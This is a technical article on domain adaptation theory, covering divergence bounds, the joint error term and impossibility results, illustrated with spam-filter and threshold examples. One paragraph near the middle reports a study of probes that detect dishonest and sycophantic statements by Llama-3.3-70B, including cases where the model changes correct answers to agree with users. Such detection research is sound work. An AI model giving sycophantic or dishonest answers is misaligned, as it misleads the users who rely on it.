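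They gave the tagger three different *representations*, which are maps from the raw inputs to the features the classifier uses. The first kept all 3 million raw features, each 0 or 1. The second used a random projection to produce 200 numbers, each a sum of the raw features with random weights. The third, structural correspondence learning, also produced 200 numbers. It starts from features that are frequent in both domains and describes the other features by how often they occur with them. A word found only in biomedical text can then end up close to a financial word that appears in similar surroundings.

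| Representation | Training loss on source | Proxy A-distance | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 0.253 |
| Random projection | 0.254 | 0.223 | 0.561 |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 0.216 |

The domain classifier misclassified only 5% of inputs using the raw features, but 44 or 45% using either of the compressed representations, which is close to guessing. Structural correspondence learning had the smallest distance and the smallest target error, which fits the theory. But the random projection had almost the same distance and by far the largest target error. The paper's text wrongly describes the random projection's target error as "much lower" than that of the raw features, when the table lists it as more than twice as high.

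Adding the source loss to the distance only partly corrects the ranking. The raw features then rank worst because their distance is so large, although the random projection made more than twice as many mistakes. (The loss isn't an error rate, so the sum is only a rough guide, but the gap between the distances is too wide for this to matter.) A random projection can make the domains harder to tell apart by discarding information, including information the tagger needs. The high source loss suggests that this happened here. If so, no linear tagger could do well on those 200 numbers in either domain, and the joint error was also large.

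In a 2010 sentiment experiment, Ben-David and colleagues used Amazon reviews of clothing, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods. They counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and discarded the rest. Vocabulary differs between products, so book reviews may not contain the words people use to complain about a deep fryer. To estimate the distance between two products, they trained a linear classifier to tell their reviews apart. This distance correlated well with the loss from training on one product and testing on the other. With clothing as the target, more distant sources led to higher target error.

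The distances were too large to be useful as numbers. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error of random guessing. Ben-David and colleagues counted the whole distance in that experiment, rather than half, because they used a version of the theorem that also allows for some labelled target reviews and compares the result with the best target classifier. They claimed that their curves had the right shape, and said explicitly that the curves were not meant as numerical stand-ins for the true error. They also treated the joint error as negligible, which is plausible for reviews, since "excellent" is praise for both a book and a toaster. All the curves concern a single target, clothing, with at most four other products as sources.

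More recent results disagree about how far the correlation extends. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a correlation above 0.9 between the estimated divergence and the actual error after a change of domain. They trained detectors for visual concepts such as "striped" on one of four sets of images and applied them to another. The sets were pictures of a single geometric shape, pictures of several shapes that all had the concept, pictures in which at least one shape had it, and abstract patterns. Detectors trained on the abstract patterns were right about 98% of the time on such patterns and 77% of the time on the single shapes.

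These conditions were favourable because a single fixed network supplied the features throughout and "striped" meant the same thing in every set, so little except the inputs could vary. The comparison also included each set paired with itself, which may have strengthened the correlation. The estimated distance for these pairs was close to zero, as it should be, and sometimes slightly negative, because a domain classifier with nothing to learn can do a little worse than chance.

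Diniz, de Faria Júnior and Ester (2026), in *PAS*, got a very different result on four standard image collections. They computed proxy A-distances on the features of several pre-trained networks and compared them with published target accuracies. The methods behind these accuracies also trained on unlabelled target images, so the comparison tests the distance as a practical guide, not the bound itself. Across all networks and domain pairs, the correlation was 0.04, where 1 would mean that accuracy fell in a straight line as distance grew. The rank correlation was −0.16, so larger distances went with slightly higher accuracy.

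The distance correlated more strongly with performance when the network stayed the same. On Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four visual styles, the correlation was 0.76 for the network ResNet-50 and 0.42 for the newer Swin-Base. Mixing networks weakens the correlation because a better network can be better at both recognising objects and telling the domains apart. For adaptation from product photos to clip art, ResNet-50 had a distance of 1.827 and an average accuracy of 52.4%, while Swin-Base had a larger distance, 1.95, and a higher accuracy, 77.1%.

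On Office-31, which has photos from Amazon, a webcam and a digital camera, the proxy A-distance often reached its maximum. With three of the six networks it was 2.00 for every pair of domains, so it couldn't rank the pairs, although accuracies for one of these networks ranged from 81% to 100%. Diniz and colleagues propose another score, which measures how much closer each target image lies to the nearest source class than to the second nearest. Its overall correlation with accuracy was 0.83. Unlike the proxy A-distance, it uses the source labels, so it can reflect whether the classes remain distinct in the target.

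*k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (Sorkhei, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern for five other measures of distance between domains, none of which uses a domain classifier. In these experiments, the networks were trained further on labelled target data. The distances predicted final accuracy poorly when the task changed along with the domain, and better when only the domain changed.

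Even with one network and one task, the distance between two domains is the same in both directions, while adaptation accuracy often differs. With ResNet-50, the distance between the Caltech and Pascal images in the ImageCLEF collection was 1.731. Adaptation from Pascal to Caltech reached 93.7% accuracy, but adaptation from Caltech to Pascal reached only 76.0%. ImageNet and Pascal were much closer, at 0.807, yet adaptation from ImageNet to Pascal still reached only 77.9%. Diniz and colleagues note that many Pascal pictures show several objects while the label names only one. A classifier can easily name the wrong object in such a picture, even if the picture resembles those it was trained on. The domain classifier is trained without these labels, so it can't detect such mistakes.

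## What does the joint error measure, and what makes it large?

The divergence ignores the task's labels, so the joint error λ has to account for any change between domains in how inputs should be labeled. Researchers also call λ "adaptability", which is confusing because a large λ is a bad sign for adaptation. λ can be large because the labels are random, the hypothesis class is too simple for the task, or the two domains require different classifiers.

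### Noise, a poor class and conflict

Write m_S and m_T for the smallest source error and the smallest target error in H. Different classifiers may achieve the two. Write b_S and b_T for the smallest errors that any classifier could have, inside H or outside it. These are above zero when labels are partly random. If an input has a 0.7 probability of being spam, every classifier is wrong about it at least 0.3 of the time. The joint error then splits exactly:

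λ = (b_S + b_T) + [(m_S − b_S) + (m_T − b_T)] + (λ − m_S − m_T).

The sum b_S + b_T is noise. The bracketed part is the shortfall of H, or how much worse H's best classifier for each domain is than the best possible one. The rest is conflict, the extra error from using one classifier for both domains.

In the mailbox example, λ is 0.1, all of it due to conflict. The rule "at least 4" is perfect for the existing users and "at least 5" is perfect for the new user, but no rule is perfect for both.

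Label noise contributes to the error in both domains, so λ was 0.2 for identical mailboxes with one label in ten wrong. Adding the same noise to the original mailboxes gives a λ of 0.28. In general, randomly flipping a share η of the labels changes an error of e to η + (1 − 2η)e, because some flips make a wrong answer right. Summed over both domains, the joint error becomes 2η + (1 − 2η)λ.

A poor hypothesis class can cause joint error even when users agree. Suppose both users receive fraudulent messages that read like personal notes and score 1, and both regard only messages with scores 1 and 5 as spam. They agree on every label and the labels are certain, but no threshold rule can flag scores 1 and 5 without also flagging scores 2 to 4. The best rule is "at least 5", which misses every message with score 1.

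| Mailboxes | Noise | Shortfall of H | Conflict | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first described | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Identical, 10% of labels wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| As first described, 10% of labels wrong | 0.2 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Both users object to scores 1 and 5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

Some conflict would defeat any classifier. The two sets of users want different things done with a message that scores 4, and a filter has to side with one of them. When labels are certain, the cheapest choice at each disputed input is to be wrong in the domain where that input is rarer. Adding up these costs gives a floor that λ can't go below, however rich H is:

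λ ≥ Σ min{D_S(x), D_T(x)}, summed over the inputs x where f_S and f_T differ.

Score 4 makes up 0.1 of the source and 0.3 of the target, so the joint error cannot go below 0.1, and the threshold rules already achieve that value.

Conflict can also arise when the source and target labels agree on every input. This can happen with the earlier pictures of circles and squares if the label is now 1 only for red squares.

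| Picture | Source share | Target share | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue circle | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 |
| Red square | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| Red circle | ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| Blue square | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |

Let H contain "1 if square", "1 if red" and their negations, without the constants this time. The shape rule is perfect on the source, where every square is red, but wrong about the blue squares in the target. The colour rule is perfect on the target, where every red picture is a square, but wrong about the red circles in the source. Each rule has a combined error of ⅓, so λ = ⅓. If H also contained the rule "1 if red and square", which is right about every picture, λ would be 0.

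*Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) describes the joint error λ as an "irreducible term". The part of λ that comes from label noise, or from the source and target domains labeling the same input differently, is irreducible, but a richer hypothesis class can remove the rest.

### How small and how large can it be?

The joint error λ is at least m_S + m_T, the sum of the lowest source error and the lowest target error that classifiers in H can reach, because no single classifier in H can do better on either domain than the best one for that domain. If the best spam filter in H misclassifies 5% of the existing users' mail, then λ is at least 0.05, whatever the new user counts as spam.

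The joint error λ is at most 1 if H contains at least one classifier along with its negation, such as "always spam" and "never spam". The errors of the two classifiers add up to 1 in each domain, so their combined errors (source plus target) add up to 2, and at least one of them must be 1 or less. Without such a pair, λ can be as high as 2, which happens when H contains only one rule and that rule is wrong about everything in both domains.

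If H contains the negation of each of its classifiers and λ is exactly 1, every classifier in H has a source error and a target error that add up to 1. This would happen if the new user received the same mail and labelled all of it the opposite way, or if the labels in both mailboxes were coin tosses. The joint error is the same in both cases, but a filter with no source error would be wrong about all of the new user's mail in the first, while every filter would be wrong half the time in the second.

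Because λ is the smallest possible sum, λ ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_T(h) for every h in H. Moving the source error to the other side gives a lower limit on the target error, to set beside the upper limit from the theorem:

**λ − ε_S(h) ≤ ε_T(h) ≤ λ + ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T).**

For the filter "at least 4", the target error lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The gap between these limits is half the divergence plus twice the source error. The divergence and the source error can both be estimated without target labels, and when both are zero, the target error equals λ.

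Suppose the new user received the same mix of mail as the existing users but still wanted to keep the shop offers at score 4. The filter "at least 4" would have a source error of 0, the divergence would be 0, and the target error would be 0.1, the same as λ. If the new user objected to those offers instead, λ and the target error would both fall to 0, but the source error and divergence would still be 0. The filter's error on the new mail would therefore depend entirely on λ, which the provider can't measure. In the red-square example, the shape rule also has no source error, and every pair of rules in H disagrees equally often in both domains, so the divergence is 0 and the shape rule's target error is λ, or ⅓.

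The lower limit also shows when a large λ forces the target error to be large. Ben-David and colleagues wrote in 2010 that if λ is large, no classifier does well on both domains, so we can't hope to find a good target classifier by training only on the source. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that if the best shared classifier is bad, making the input distributions more alike can't make the target error small. This is true when the source error is low. For example, if λ is 0.4 and the source error is 0.05, the target error must be at least 0.35.

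It is wrong when λ is large because of noise in the source. Suppose 40% of the existing users' spam labels are wrong at random, while the new user, who has the same mail and the same tastes, never makes a mistake. Every filter then has a source error of at least 0.4, and λ is 0.4. But "at least 4" still has the lowest source error of any rule, so with enough mail the provider will find it, and it makes no mistakes for the new user. The limits on this filter's error for the new user are 0 and 0.8, which are correct but too wide to be of much use.

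Kouw and Loog (2019) put this more carefully in *A review of domain adaptation without target labels*, saying that if the joint error is too large, there is no guarantee that the source classifier will do well in the target. Their version of the bound compares the source-trained classifier with the best target classifier, and it contains 2λ instead of λ. For identical mailboxes with 10% noise, this bound would allow the source-trained filter's error to be up to 0.4 higher than that of the best target filter, even though with large samples the source-trained filter would be no worse.

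### What happens when the class grows?

Adding classifiers to H never raises λ, because the minimum is taken over more candidates, and never lowers the divergence, because the maximum is taken over more pairs. The divergence can rise as high as the L1 distance. Both effects appear in the mailbox example if the threshold rules include "at least 6", which never marks a message as spam.

| Hypothesis class | Smallest source error | ½ d_HΔH | λ | Smallest bound |
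|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always spam" and "never spam" | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Threshold rules | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All rules based on the score | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

With only constant rules, the divergence between the mailboxes is zero, but λ is 0.6 because the better constant rule, "never spam", is wrong about 40% of the old users' mail and 20% of the new user's. Moving to threshold rules lowers λ by 0.5 and raises half the divergence by only 0.2. Allowing all rules doesn't help, because λ is already as low as it can be and the divergence now includes the combined difference at scores 2 and 4. The filter "at least 4" belongs to both of the larger classes. Its target error is 0.3 in both, but its bound rises from 0.3 to 0.5 because of other rules that the provider doesn't intend to use.

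With real messages, the trade-off is more extreme. If no message appears in both mailboxes, the class of all functions includes ones that apply one rule to old messages and another to new ones, so λ contains only noise. But the half-divergence is then 1, which makes the bound uninformative for every filter because no error rate can exceed 1.

Enlarging H can't make both terms small if transfer is in fact poor. The bound holds for every classifier in H, so rearranging it gives

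½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ ≥ ε_T(h) − ε_S(h).

If a class contains the filter "at least 4", its half-divergence and joint error λ add up to at least 0.3. Adding more rules to the class can lower λ and raise the divergence, but it can't bring the sum below 0.3.

In the red-square example, adding the rule "1 if red and square" and its negation to H lowers λ from ⅓ to 0. But the new rule and the shape rule disagree on blue squares, which make up a third of the target and none of the source, so the half-divergence rises from 0 to ⅓. The two changes cancel, and the bound for the shape rule stays at ⅓.

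This is still an improvement, since unlabelled pictures are enough to estimate the divergence. Someone using the small class would find no source error and no divergence, and might trust the shape rule. With the larger class, they would find a divergence in the same pictures and have reason to doubt the rule. However, enlarging the class can't reveal the problem when the old users call a message spam and the new user wants it.

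A class with a higher VC dimension also has a larger sampling correction, so estimating its divergence takes more unlabelled data.

### Why do researchers treat it as negligible?

In 2006, Ben-David and colleagues assumed λ was small and explained why they needed to. In ordinary learning, a large training sample is enough to detect a poor class, because every classifier in the class has a high training error. In domain adaptation, a labelling function can match some classifier in H on the source inputs but be far from every classifier in H on the target inputs. They believed this doesn't happen in realistic problems when H is rich enough, since the labelling function is usually "similarly simple" in both domains.

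That is a belief about typical problems, and they offer no measurements to support it. A small λ requires one rule that works in both domains, which similar simplicity doesn't guarantee. In the red-square example, one feature is enough to label each domain, so the two are equally simple, but the features differ and λ is ⅓. A richer H would contain a rule that works in both domains in this case, but it would also increase the divergence, as just described.

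In the 2010 article, Ben-David and colleagues give a more concrete argument for ignoring λ in their experiment with Amazon reviews. They expect that a single sentiment classifier can do well on all products by giving a high positive weight to every positive word and a high negative weight to every negative word. They concede that in general one can't assume any relationship between f_S and f_T. They give no figure for λ, although they had 1,600 labelled reviews of each product, including the target.

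The argument is good evidence against serious conflict. There will be some, since one of the positive book reviews in the paper praises a novel for making the reader cry, which would not be praise for a kitchen appliance, but few words switch between positive and negative like this. The argument doesn't cover noise or the limits of a linear classifier. In one of the paper's negative reviews, the owner of a deep fryer loves the way it cooks but is returning it because the lid won't stay closed, and a classifier that adds up word weights could easily get that review wrong. If the best linear classifier for each product were wrong about one review in ten, λ would be at least 0.2 even with no conflict.

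Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found a universal classifier in a different setting, though they don't use the bound. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect when Llama-3.3-70B says something untrue or dishonest. They measured performance by the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen honest example above a randomly chosen dishonest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Probes scored above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on. Probes trained on other types scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model had changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user. But a single probe trained on all the types together did well on every one.

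One of their data sets looks like an extreme case of conflict. Its prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement goes against what the user expects and counts as a lie. A probe trained only on this data scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, so it mostly ranked them the wrong way round. If a classifier could see only the statement, the labels would be reversed between the two kinds of data and λ would be large. But the activations also reflect the prompt, so one probe can handle both kinds.

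These results suggest that λ can be small across quite different domains even when transfer between them fails. Failed transfer therefore isn't evidence of a large λ, a point that Ying and colleagues make about truth directions in general. (Their score depends only on ranking. A probe could rank well in every domain and still need a different cut-off in each, so λ may be larger than the scores suggest.)

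Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Euclid's Gift* that λ will vanish as models grow. They trained vision-language models on about 30,000 geometry problems to improve their general spatial reasoning, and used the bound to explain why this should work, with geometry as the source and spatial reasoning as the target. They expect larger models, more data and better training to eventually produce a model with almost no errors on either, so they set λ to zero and keep only the source error and the divergence.

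Lian and colleagues may well be right that λ is small. A geometry diagram and a video of a room are easy to tell apart, so a sufficiently flexible model can treat each correctly. But the same flexibility raises the divergence. A class rich enough to contain a model that is right about everything presumably also contains one that is right about geometry and wrong about everything else. As in the yellow pixel example, such a pair raises the half-divergence to 1 and makes the bound useless. Lian and colleagues suppose that the divergence is small because geometry covers so many spatial regularities, and say that it can't be observed directly because no data set represents spatial reasoning as a whole. The source error is therefore the only term they can measure.

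Their experiments support geometry training better than the bound does. After geometry training, mean accuracy rose from 36.6% to 41.8% on VSI-Bench, a test about videos of indoor scenes, and from 31.4% to 38.1% on MindCube, which tests reasoning across viewpoints. The same amount of training on another spatial data set helped less. RoboBrain2.0-32B, for example, went from 43.1% to 49.6% on VSI-Bench with geometry and to 46.7% with the other data. These accuracies don't show that λ is large, since a better model in the same class might do well on both geometry and the spatial tests. But none of the tested models did well enough on both to justify dropping λ.

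Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Data Value in the Age of Scaling*, drop the joint error for another reason. They derive a bound for language models trained on a mixture of real and synthetic data, and use it to rank the contributors of that data. They leave the remainder containing the joint error out of the ranking because they treat it as a constant that doesn't affect the order. But the joint error includes the ideal joint model's loss on the training mixture, and each contributor supplies a different mixture. A contributor whose questions look normal but whose answers are systematically wrong would have a small distance from the test data and a large joint error. The joint error measures this problem directly, though other parts of the score also depend on the answers and might expose such a contributor.

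In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) state a bound with no joint error for reward models, which learn to predict which of two responses people prefer. The target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the source data must move to match the target data. They assume that a single true reward function determines preferences in both domains, and that the learned reward changes only gradually between similar responses.

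This isn't enough to remove λ. The error they define depends on which response people preferred, but the proof averages the difference between the learned rewards of two responses, regardless of which one people preferred. The proof therefore limits how much the model's scores can shift between domains, but not how often people would disagree with them. Suppose the model rewards length, and people in the source prefer the longer of two answers. In the target, each answer is the same except for one extra word, and people prefer the shorter one. A single f can produce both patterns because it takes the whole text as input. The distance between source and target is tiny and the model's scores hardly change, but its choices, which were right in the source, are wrong in the target.

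Their main experiment rules out this kind of conflict by keeping preferences the same in every language. They machine-translated English Reddit posts into Korean, Thai and Chinese and kept the readers' votes. The joint error is still far from zero. Reward models trained on labelled data from both languages chose the preferred answer in only 63% to 72% of the target pairs. If no model in the class does much better, λ is at least about 0.3 before the errors on English are added, probably because votes are a noisy guide to quality and the model was small. Transfer still worked well. On Korean legal questions, a model trained only on English preferences was 60% accurate. Their method raised this to 68% without Korean labels, and training on Korean preferences gave 69%.

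## Why can unlabelled data not reveal the joint error?

The joint error λ depends on target labels, so two target domains can produce the same unlabelled data but have very different joint errors.

Suppose source inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and target inputs are uniform on the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. H contains the threshold rules that output 1 below some number t and 0 from t upwards. Source labels are 1 below 0.5 and 0 above it, so the rule with t = 0.5 has a source error of 0. Two threshold rules disagree on an interval, so half the divergence is the largest difference between the fractions of source and target inputs that fall in the same interval. That difference is 0.5, because the interval from 0 to 0.5 contains half the source inputs and no target inputs, and no interval has a larger difference.

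Here are three possible ways for the target inputs to have labels, with the consequences for the rule t = 0.5.

| Target labels | λ | Bound on target error | True target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 below 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| All 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the first case, the rule t = 0.5 makes no mistakes in either domain. In the second, moving t from 0.5 towards 0.8 reduces target error as fast as it increases source error, so their sum stays at 0.3. In the third, the best joint rule is t = 1.5, which makes no mistakes on the target but misclassifies half the source.

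The learner has the same data in all three cases, because the source sample depends on D_S and f_S, and the unlabelled target sample depends only on D_T. Any method of estimating λ from these samples must therefore give the same answers with the same probabilities in each case. If a method has a 90% chance of giving an estimate below 0.2 when λ is 0, it has the same chance of doing so when λ is 0.5. More data doesn't help, because even someone who knew both input distributions and every source label exactly couldn't tell which of the three cases was true.

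The data are compatible with every value of λ from 0 to 0.75, a wider range than these three cases span. The rules t = 0.5 and t = 1.5 give opposite answers on every target input, so their target errors add up to 1. Their source errors are 0 and 0.5, so their combined errors add up to 1.5. The smaller combined error is therefore at most 0.75, and λ can't exceed it. λ reaches 0.75 if the target labels are 1 up to 1, 0 between 1 and 1.25, and 1 above 1.25.

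Suppose we know the source distribution completely, including its labels, and also the distribution of target inputs. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that this determines the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if a further assumption fixes the target labels. A weaker assumption may be enough to fix the joint error, because many labellings can give the same joint error, but it must still be about the target labels.

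Covariate shift is the usual candidate. In the threshold example it rules out the second and third cases, because source inputs between 0.5 and 1 have label 0 and covariate shift requires target inputs there to have the same label. But there are no source inputs above 1, so it doesn't determine the target labels there. λ is 0 if those labels are all 0 and 0.5 if they are all 1.

Even when the domains overlap completely, someone has to know which assumption holds. Garg and colleagues compare covariate shift with *label shift*, where the share of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Their example uses two overlapping bell curves, but email can illustrate the same comparison. Suppose half of the existing users' mail is spam, all of that spam is promotional, and half of their other mail is promotional too. Promotional messages then make up 75% of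 their mail, and two-thirds of those messages are spam. The new user's mail is 90% promotional.

Covariate shift and label shift can both fit the new user's unlabelled mail perfectly and still give different values of λ. Under covariate shift, two-thirds of the promotional mail is spam, so a filter that flags all promotional mail is wrong about 30% of messages. Under label shift, 80% of the mail must be spam, because that 80% and half of the other 20% together make up the 90% that is promotional. The same filter is then wrong about only 10% of messages. The filter has a source error of 0.25 and is the best joint rule in both cases, so λ is 0.55 under covariate shift and 0.35 under label shift.

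### What would be enough for a guarantee?

In their paper on impossibility theorems, Ben-David and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated algorithm could get around this, since λ might matter only for a simple learner that just fits the source data.

They define a learner as any function that takes m labelled source examples and n unlabelled target inputs and returns a classifier, which doesn't have to belong to H. The learner succeeds, for given ε and δ, if with probability at least 1 − δ its classifier's target error is within ε of the lowest target error in H. A condition *suffices for domain adaptation* if a single learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets the condition, for every positive ε and δ, with sample sizes that depend only on ε and δ. For a quantity such as λ, the condition is that the quantity lies below some positive threshold, which may also depend on ε and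 δ.

These requirements fix the learner and the sample sizes before the domains are chosen, so a method that happens to suit one pair of domains doesn't meet them.

By this definition, a small divergence and a small λ together suffice. Suppose half the divergence and λ are both at most ε/4, and the source sample is large enough for the learner to find a classifier whose source error is within ε/4 of the best in H. The best source error is at most λ, so this classifier's source error is at most ε/2. The bound then limits its target error to ε/2 + ε/4 + ε/4 = ε. The learner can achieve this without adaptation, using only the source sample.

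That argument does not use the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David and colleagues prove that adding it would not make either of the other two conditions unnecessary.

### Small divergence and covariate shift are not enough

The construction places six target points on a line at the even positions from 0 to 10, all with label 1, and six source points at the odd positions from 1 to 11, all with label 0. Each point is equally likely within its domain. (The original scales the points to fit between 0 and 1, which changes nothing.) H again contains the rules that output 1 below a threshold.

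Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no point has two different labels. The divergence is small because source and target points alternate, so their counts in any interval differ by at most one. The largest gap in probability is therefore 1/6, and the HΔH-divergence is twice that, 1/3.

The joint error is nevertheless close to 1. A threshold rule can correctly output 1 on the first target point without making a mistake on the source. To be right about each further target point, it must also output 1 on the source point just before it, which is a mistake. Each further correct target point therefore adds as much source error as it removes target error, so the smallest combined error is 5/6. The rule "always 0" has no source error and is wrong about the whole target. The bound on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1, which equals its actual target error.

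The paper gives the divergence as ξ and the joint error as 1 − ξ, where ξ is the distance between neighbouring points. These values are approximate. With N points in each domain, the divergence is 2/N and the joint error λ is 1 − 1/N, so as N grows, the divergence approaches 0 and λ approaches 1.

To extend this to a theorem about every learner, we fix the inputs and source labels and consider two possible target labellings: g, which labels every target point 1, as before, and g′, which labels every target point 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and the divergence is the same. H also contains a perfect target classifier for each labelling, "always 1" for g and "always 0" for g′.

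For any learner and any data set, the returned classifier is right under g′ on exactly the target points where it is wrong under g. Its two target errors therefore add up to 1, so at least one of them is ½ or more. Each data set is equally probable under g and g′, so the probability of an error of at least ½ under g and the corresponding probability under g′ add up to at least 1. So under at least one of the two labellings, the learner has a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½, whatever the sample sizes.

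This is the proof of the paper's Theorem 2 for threshold rules. The full theorem covers any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs.

The two labellings have joint errors of 5/6 and 0. A learner that knew which of these was the true λ would also know which labelling was true, and could choose the perfect classifier. In this pair of cases, estimating λ is exactly as hard as the original problem.

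### Small joint error and covariate shift are not enough either

Theorem 1 of the same paper instead drops the condition on the divergence. For any given learner, there are domains on which covariate shift holds and λ is arbitrarily small, but the target error is at least ½ with probability at least ½. The theorem applies to threshold rules, linear classifiers, and other classes that can pick out a nested series of sets.

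This is the same idea as in the shape-and-colour example. Suppose source inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and all have label 1, while target inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. If the target labels are all 1, the rule t = 1 is perfect in both domains. If they are all 0, the rule t = 0.5 is perfect in both, so the joint error λ is 0 in either case. In the paper's construction, a few source points also lie among the target points, but they make up so little of the source that λ stays small.

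Knowing λ would not help here, since both possibilities have the same λ. But the half-divergence is 1, so the bound is at least 1 and shows that target error could be high. In the interleaved example the divergence is small, and the whole risk of high target error lies in λ, which the learner can't compute.

Ben-David and colleagues conclude that covariate shift is "in a sense irrelevant" in this setting. Assuming it can't replace a small divergence or a small λ, and the assumption is unnecessary when both are small. They also show that reweighting source examples to resemble the target can greatly reduce the error in one task but greatly increase it in another that yields the same data.

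### Are these only worst cases?

The theorems show that no learner succeeds on every pair of domains that meets the conditions. They don't imply that adaptation usually fails, and the impossibility paper remarks that it clearly works in practice. One objection to the theorems is that no known task has labels that alternate from one point to the next.

Source and target images normally have no inputs in common, according to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023). If two hospitals have different X-ray equipment, it says, the chance of finding nearly identical images in both sets is zero. Ben-David and colleagues note that when there are far more possible inputs than examples, the same input is unlikely to appear in both the source sample and the target sample, so any labels are consistent with covariate shift. They add that the source in their examples could give every target point a very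 small probability. Enough source data would then include some target points, but the definition fixes the sample size before the domains, so one can always choose a probability too small for a sample of that size to be likely to include any.

The labels are the unrealistic part of the interleaved example. Ben-David and colleagues believed in 2006 that real labels are similarly simple in both domains, but this doesn't exclude the example, because each domain has only one label. Only the combined rule is complicated, since it changes label eleven times along twelve points. Excluding the example requires the stronger assumption that a single simple rule works for both domains, which is almost the same as assuming that λ is small.

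That assumption is often reasonable for real tasks. If no classifier in H can tell one hospital's X-rays from another's, it would be very odd for the two sets to have opposite diagnoses. But λ can matter without being near 1. In the second case in the opening table, the target differs only in its cut-off, as with a new user who is a little stricter about spam, and this raises the bound from 0.5 to 0.8.

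There is also experimental evidence that target error is easier to estimate in typical cases than in the worst ones. Garg and colleagues predict target accuracy from a classifier's confidence. They choose a confidence level so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then estimate target error as the share of target inputs below the same level. Across several image and text collections, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The method uses no target labels, so it would return the same answer for all three cases in the opening table. Its success is evidence about the kinds of change found in those collections, and Garg and colleagues state that it must fail on others.

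### What if the source covers the whole target?

Both impossibility proofs rely on target inputs that the source never or rarely produces. Urner (2013), in *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, finds it unsurprising that adaptation can fail then. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved a stronger result that does not rely on such inputs.

They assume covariate shift and also that every input is at least half as probable in the source as in the target. This minimum ratio of source to target probability is called the *weight ratio*, here C = ½. H contains only the two constant rules, "always 0" and "always 1", and one of them is perfect on the target. The HΔH-divergence is zero, because the two rules disagree on every input in both domains. One labelled target example would settle which rule is right. Without it, no learner can reach a target error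 of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where ε + δ is below ½, if the total number of labelled source and unlabelled target examples is below

√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) · |X| ),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs.

There are 2^64 possible black-and-white images of only 8 by 8 pixels. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the learner needs more than 3.3 billion examples to choose between two constant classifiers.

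The square root arises as it does in the birthday problem. Suppose the source is uniform over all inputs, half labelled 1 and half labelled 0 with no pattern, and the target is uniform over one of these halves. To find out which half, the learner needs to see the same input in both samples, with its label in the source sample and without it in the target sample. Each pair of a source example and a target example matches with probability 1/|X|, so a match becomes likely at roughly |X| pairs, which requires about √|X| examples in each sample.

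In this example λ is ½ whichever half is the target, because each constant rule is wrong on half the source and one of them is perfect on the target. The bound is therefore 1 for both rules, although one has a target error of 0 and the other has a target error of 1. Even a learner that knew λ exactly could not tell which rule was better.

Scattered labels are another worst case, so Ben-David and Urner also consider labels that can't change over short distances. Let the inputs have d features between 0 and 1, and suppose that any two inputs with different labels are at least 1/L apart. As Redko and colleagues state the result, the total number of examples must then be at least

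√( (L + 1)^d · (1 − 2(ε + δ)) ).

With L = 3 and the same ε and δ, this is about 810,000 examples for 20 features and about 870 trillion for 50. Smooth labels help only if there are few features or the learner has more information.

The same line of work has positive results that depend on what the learner knows beforehand. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) separates knowledge about the source from knowledge about the target. Suppose the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect source classifier. Under covariate shift, a classifier gets the same inputs wrong in both domains, and the target probability of those inputs is at most 1/C times their source probability. With C = ½, a source error of 0.01 means a target error of at most 0.02, so labelled source data are enough.

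Domain adaptation is much harder if the known class contains a perfect rule for the target but not for the source, as with the class of two constant rules. One algorithm divides the input space into small boxes, discards every source example whose box contains no target input, and trains on the rest. This works if the labels don't change within a box, but it can take an enormous number of unlabelled target inputs to find out which boxes to keep.

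| Method | What the learner must know beforehand | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| H-divergence bound | An upper limit on λ | Labelled source, unlabelled source and target |
| Source-perfect class | Covariate shift, a minimum weight ratio, a class with a perfect source classifier | Labelled source |
| Nearest neighbour | Covariate shift, a minimum weight ratio, labels that rarely change over short distances | Labelled source, exponentially more with each added feature |
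| Box algorithm | Covariate shift, a minimum weight ratio, a class with a perfect target classifier, a gap between the two labels | A moderate labelled source sample, a very large unlabelled target sample |

The nearest-neighbour method gives each target input the label of the closest source example. With two features, L = 3, C = ½, and ε = δ = 0.1, its guarantee requires about 39 billion labelled source examples, though far fewer may be enough in practice.

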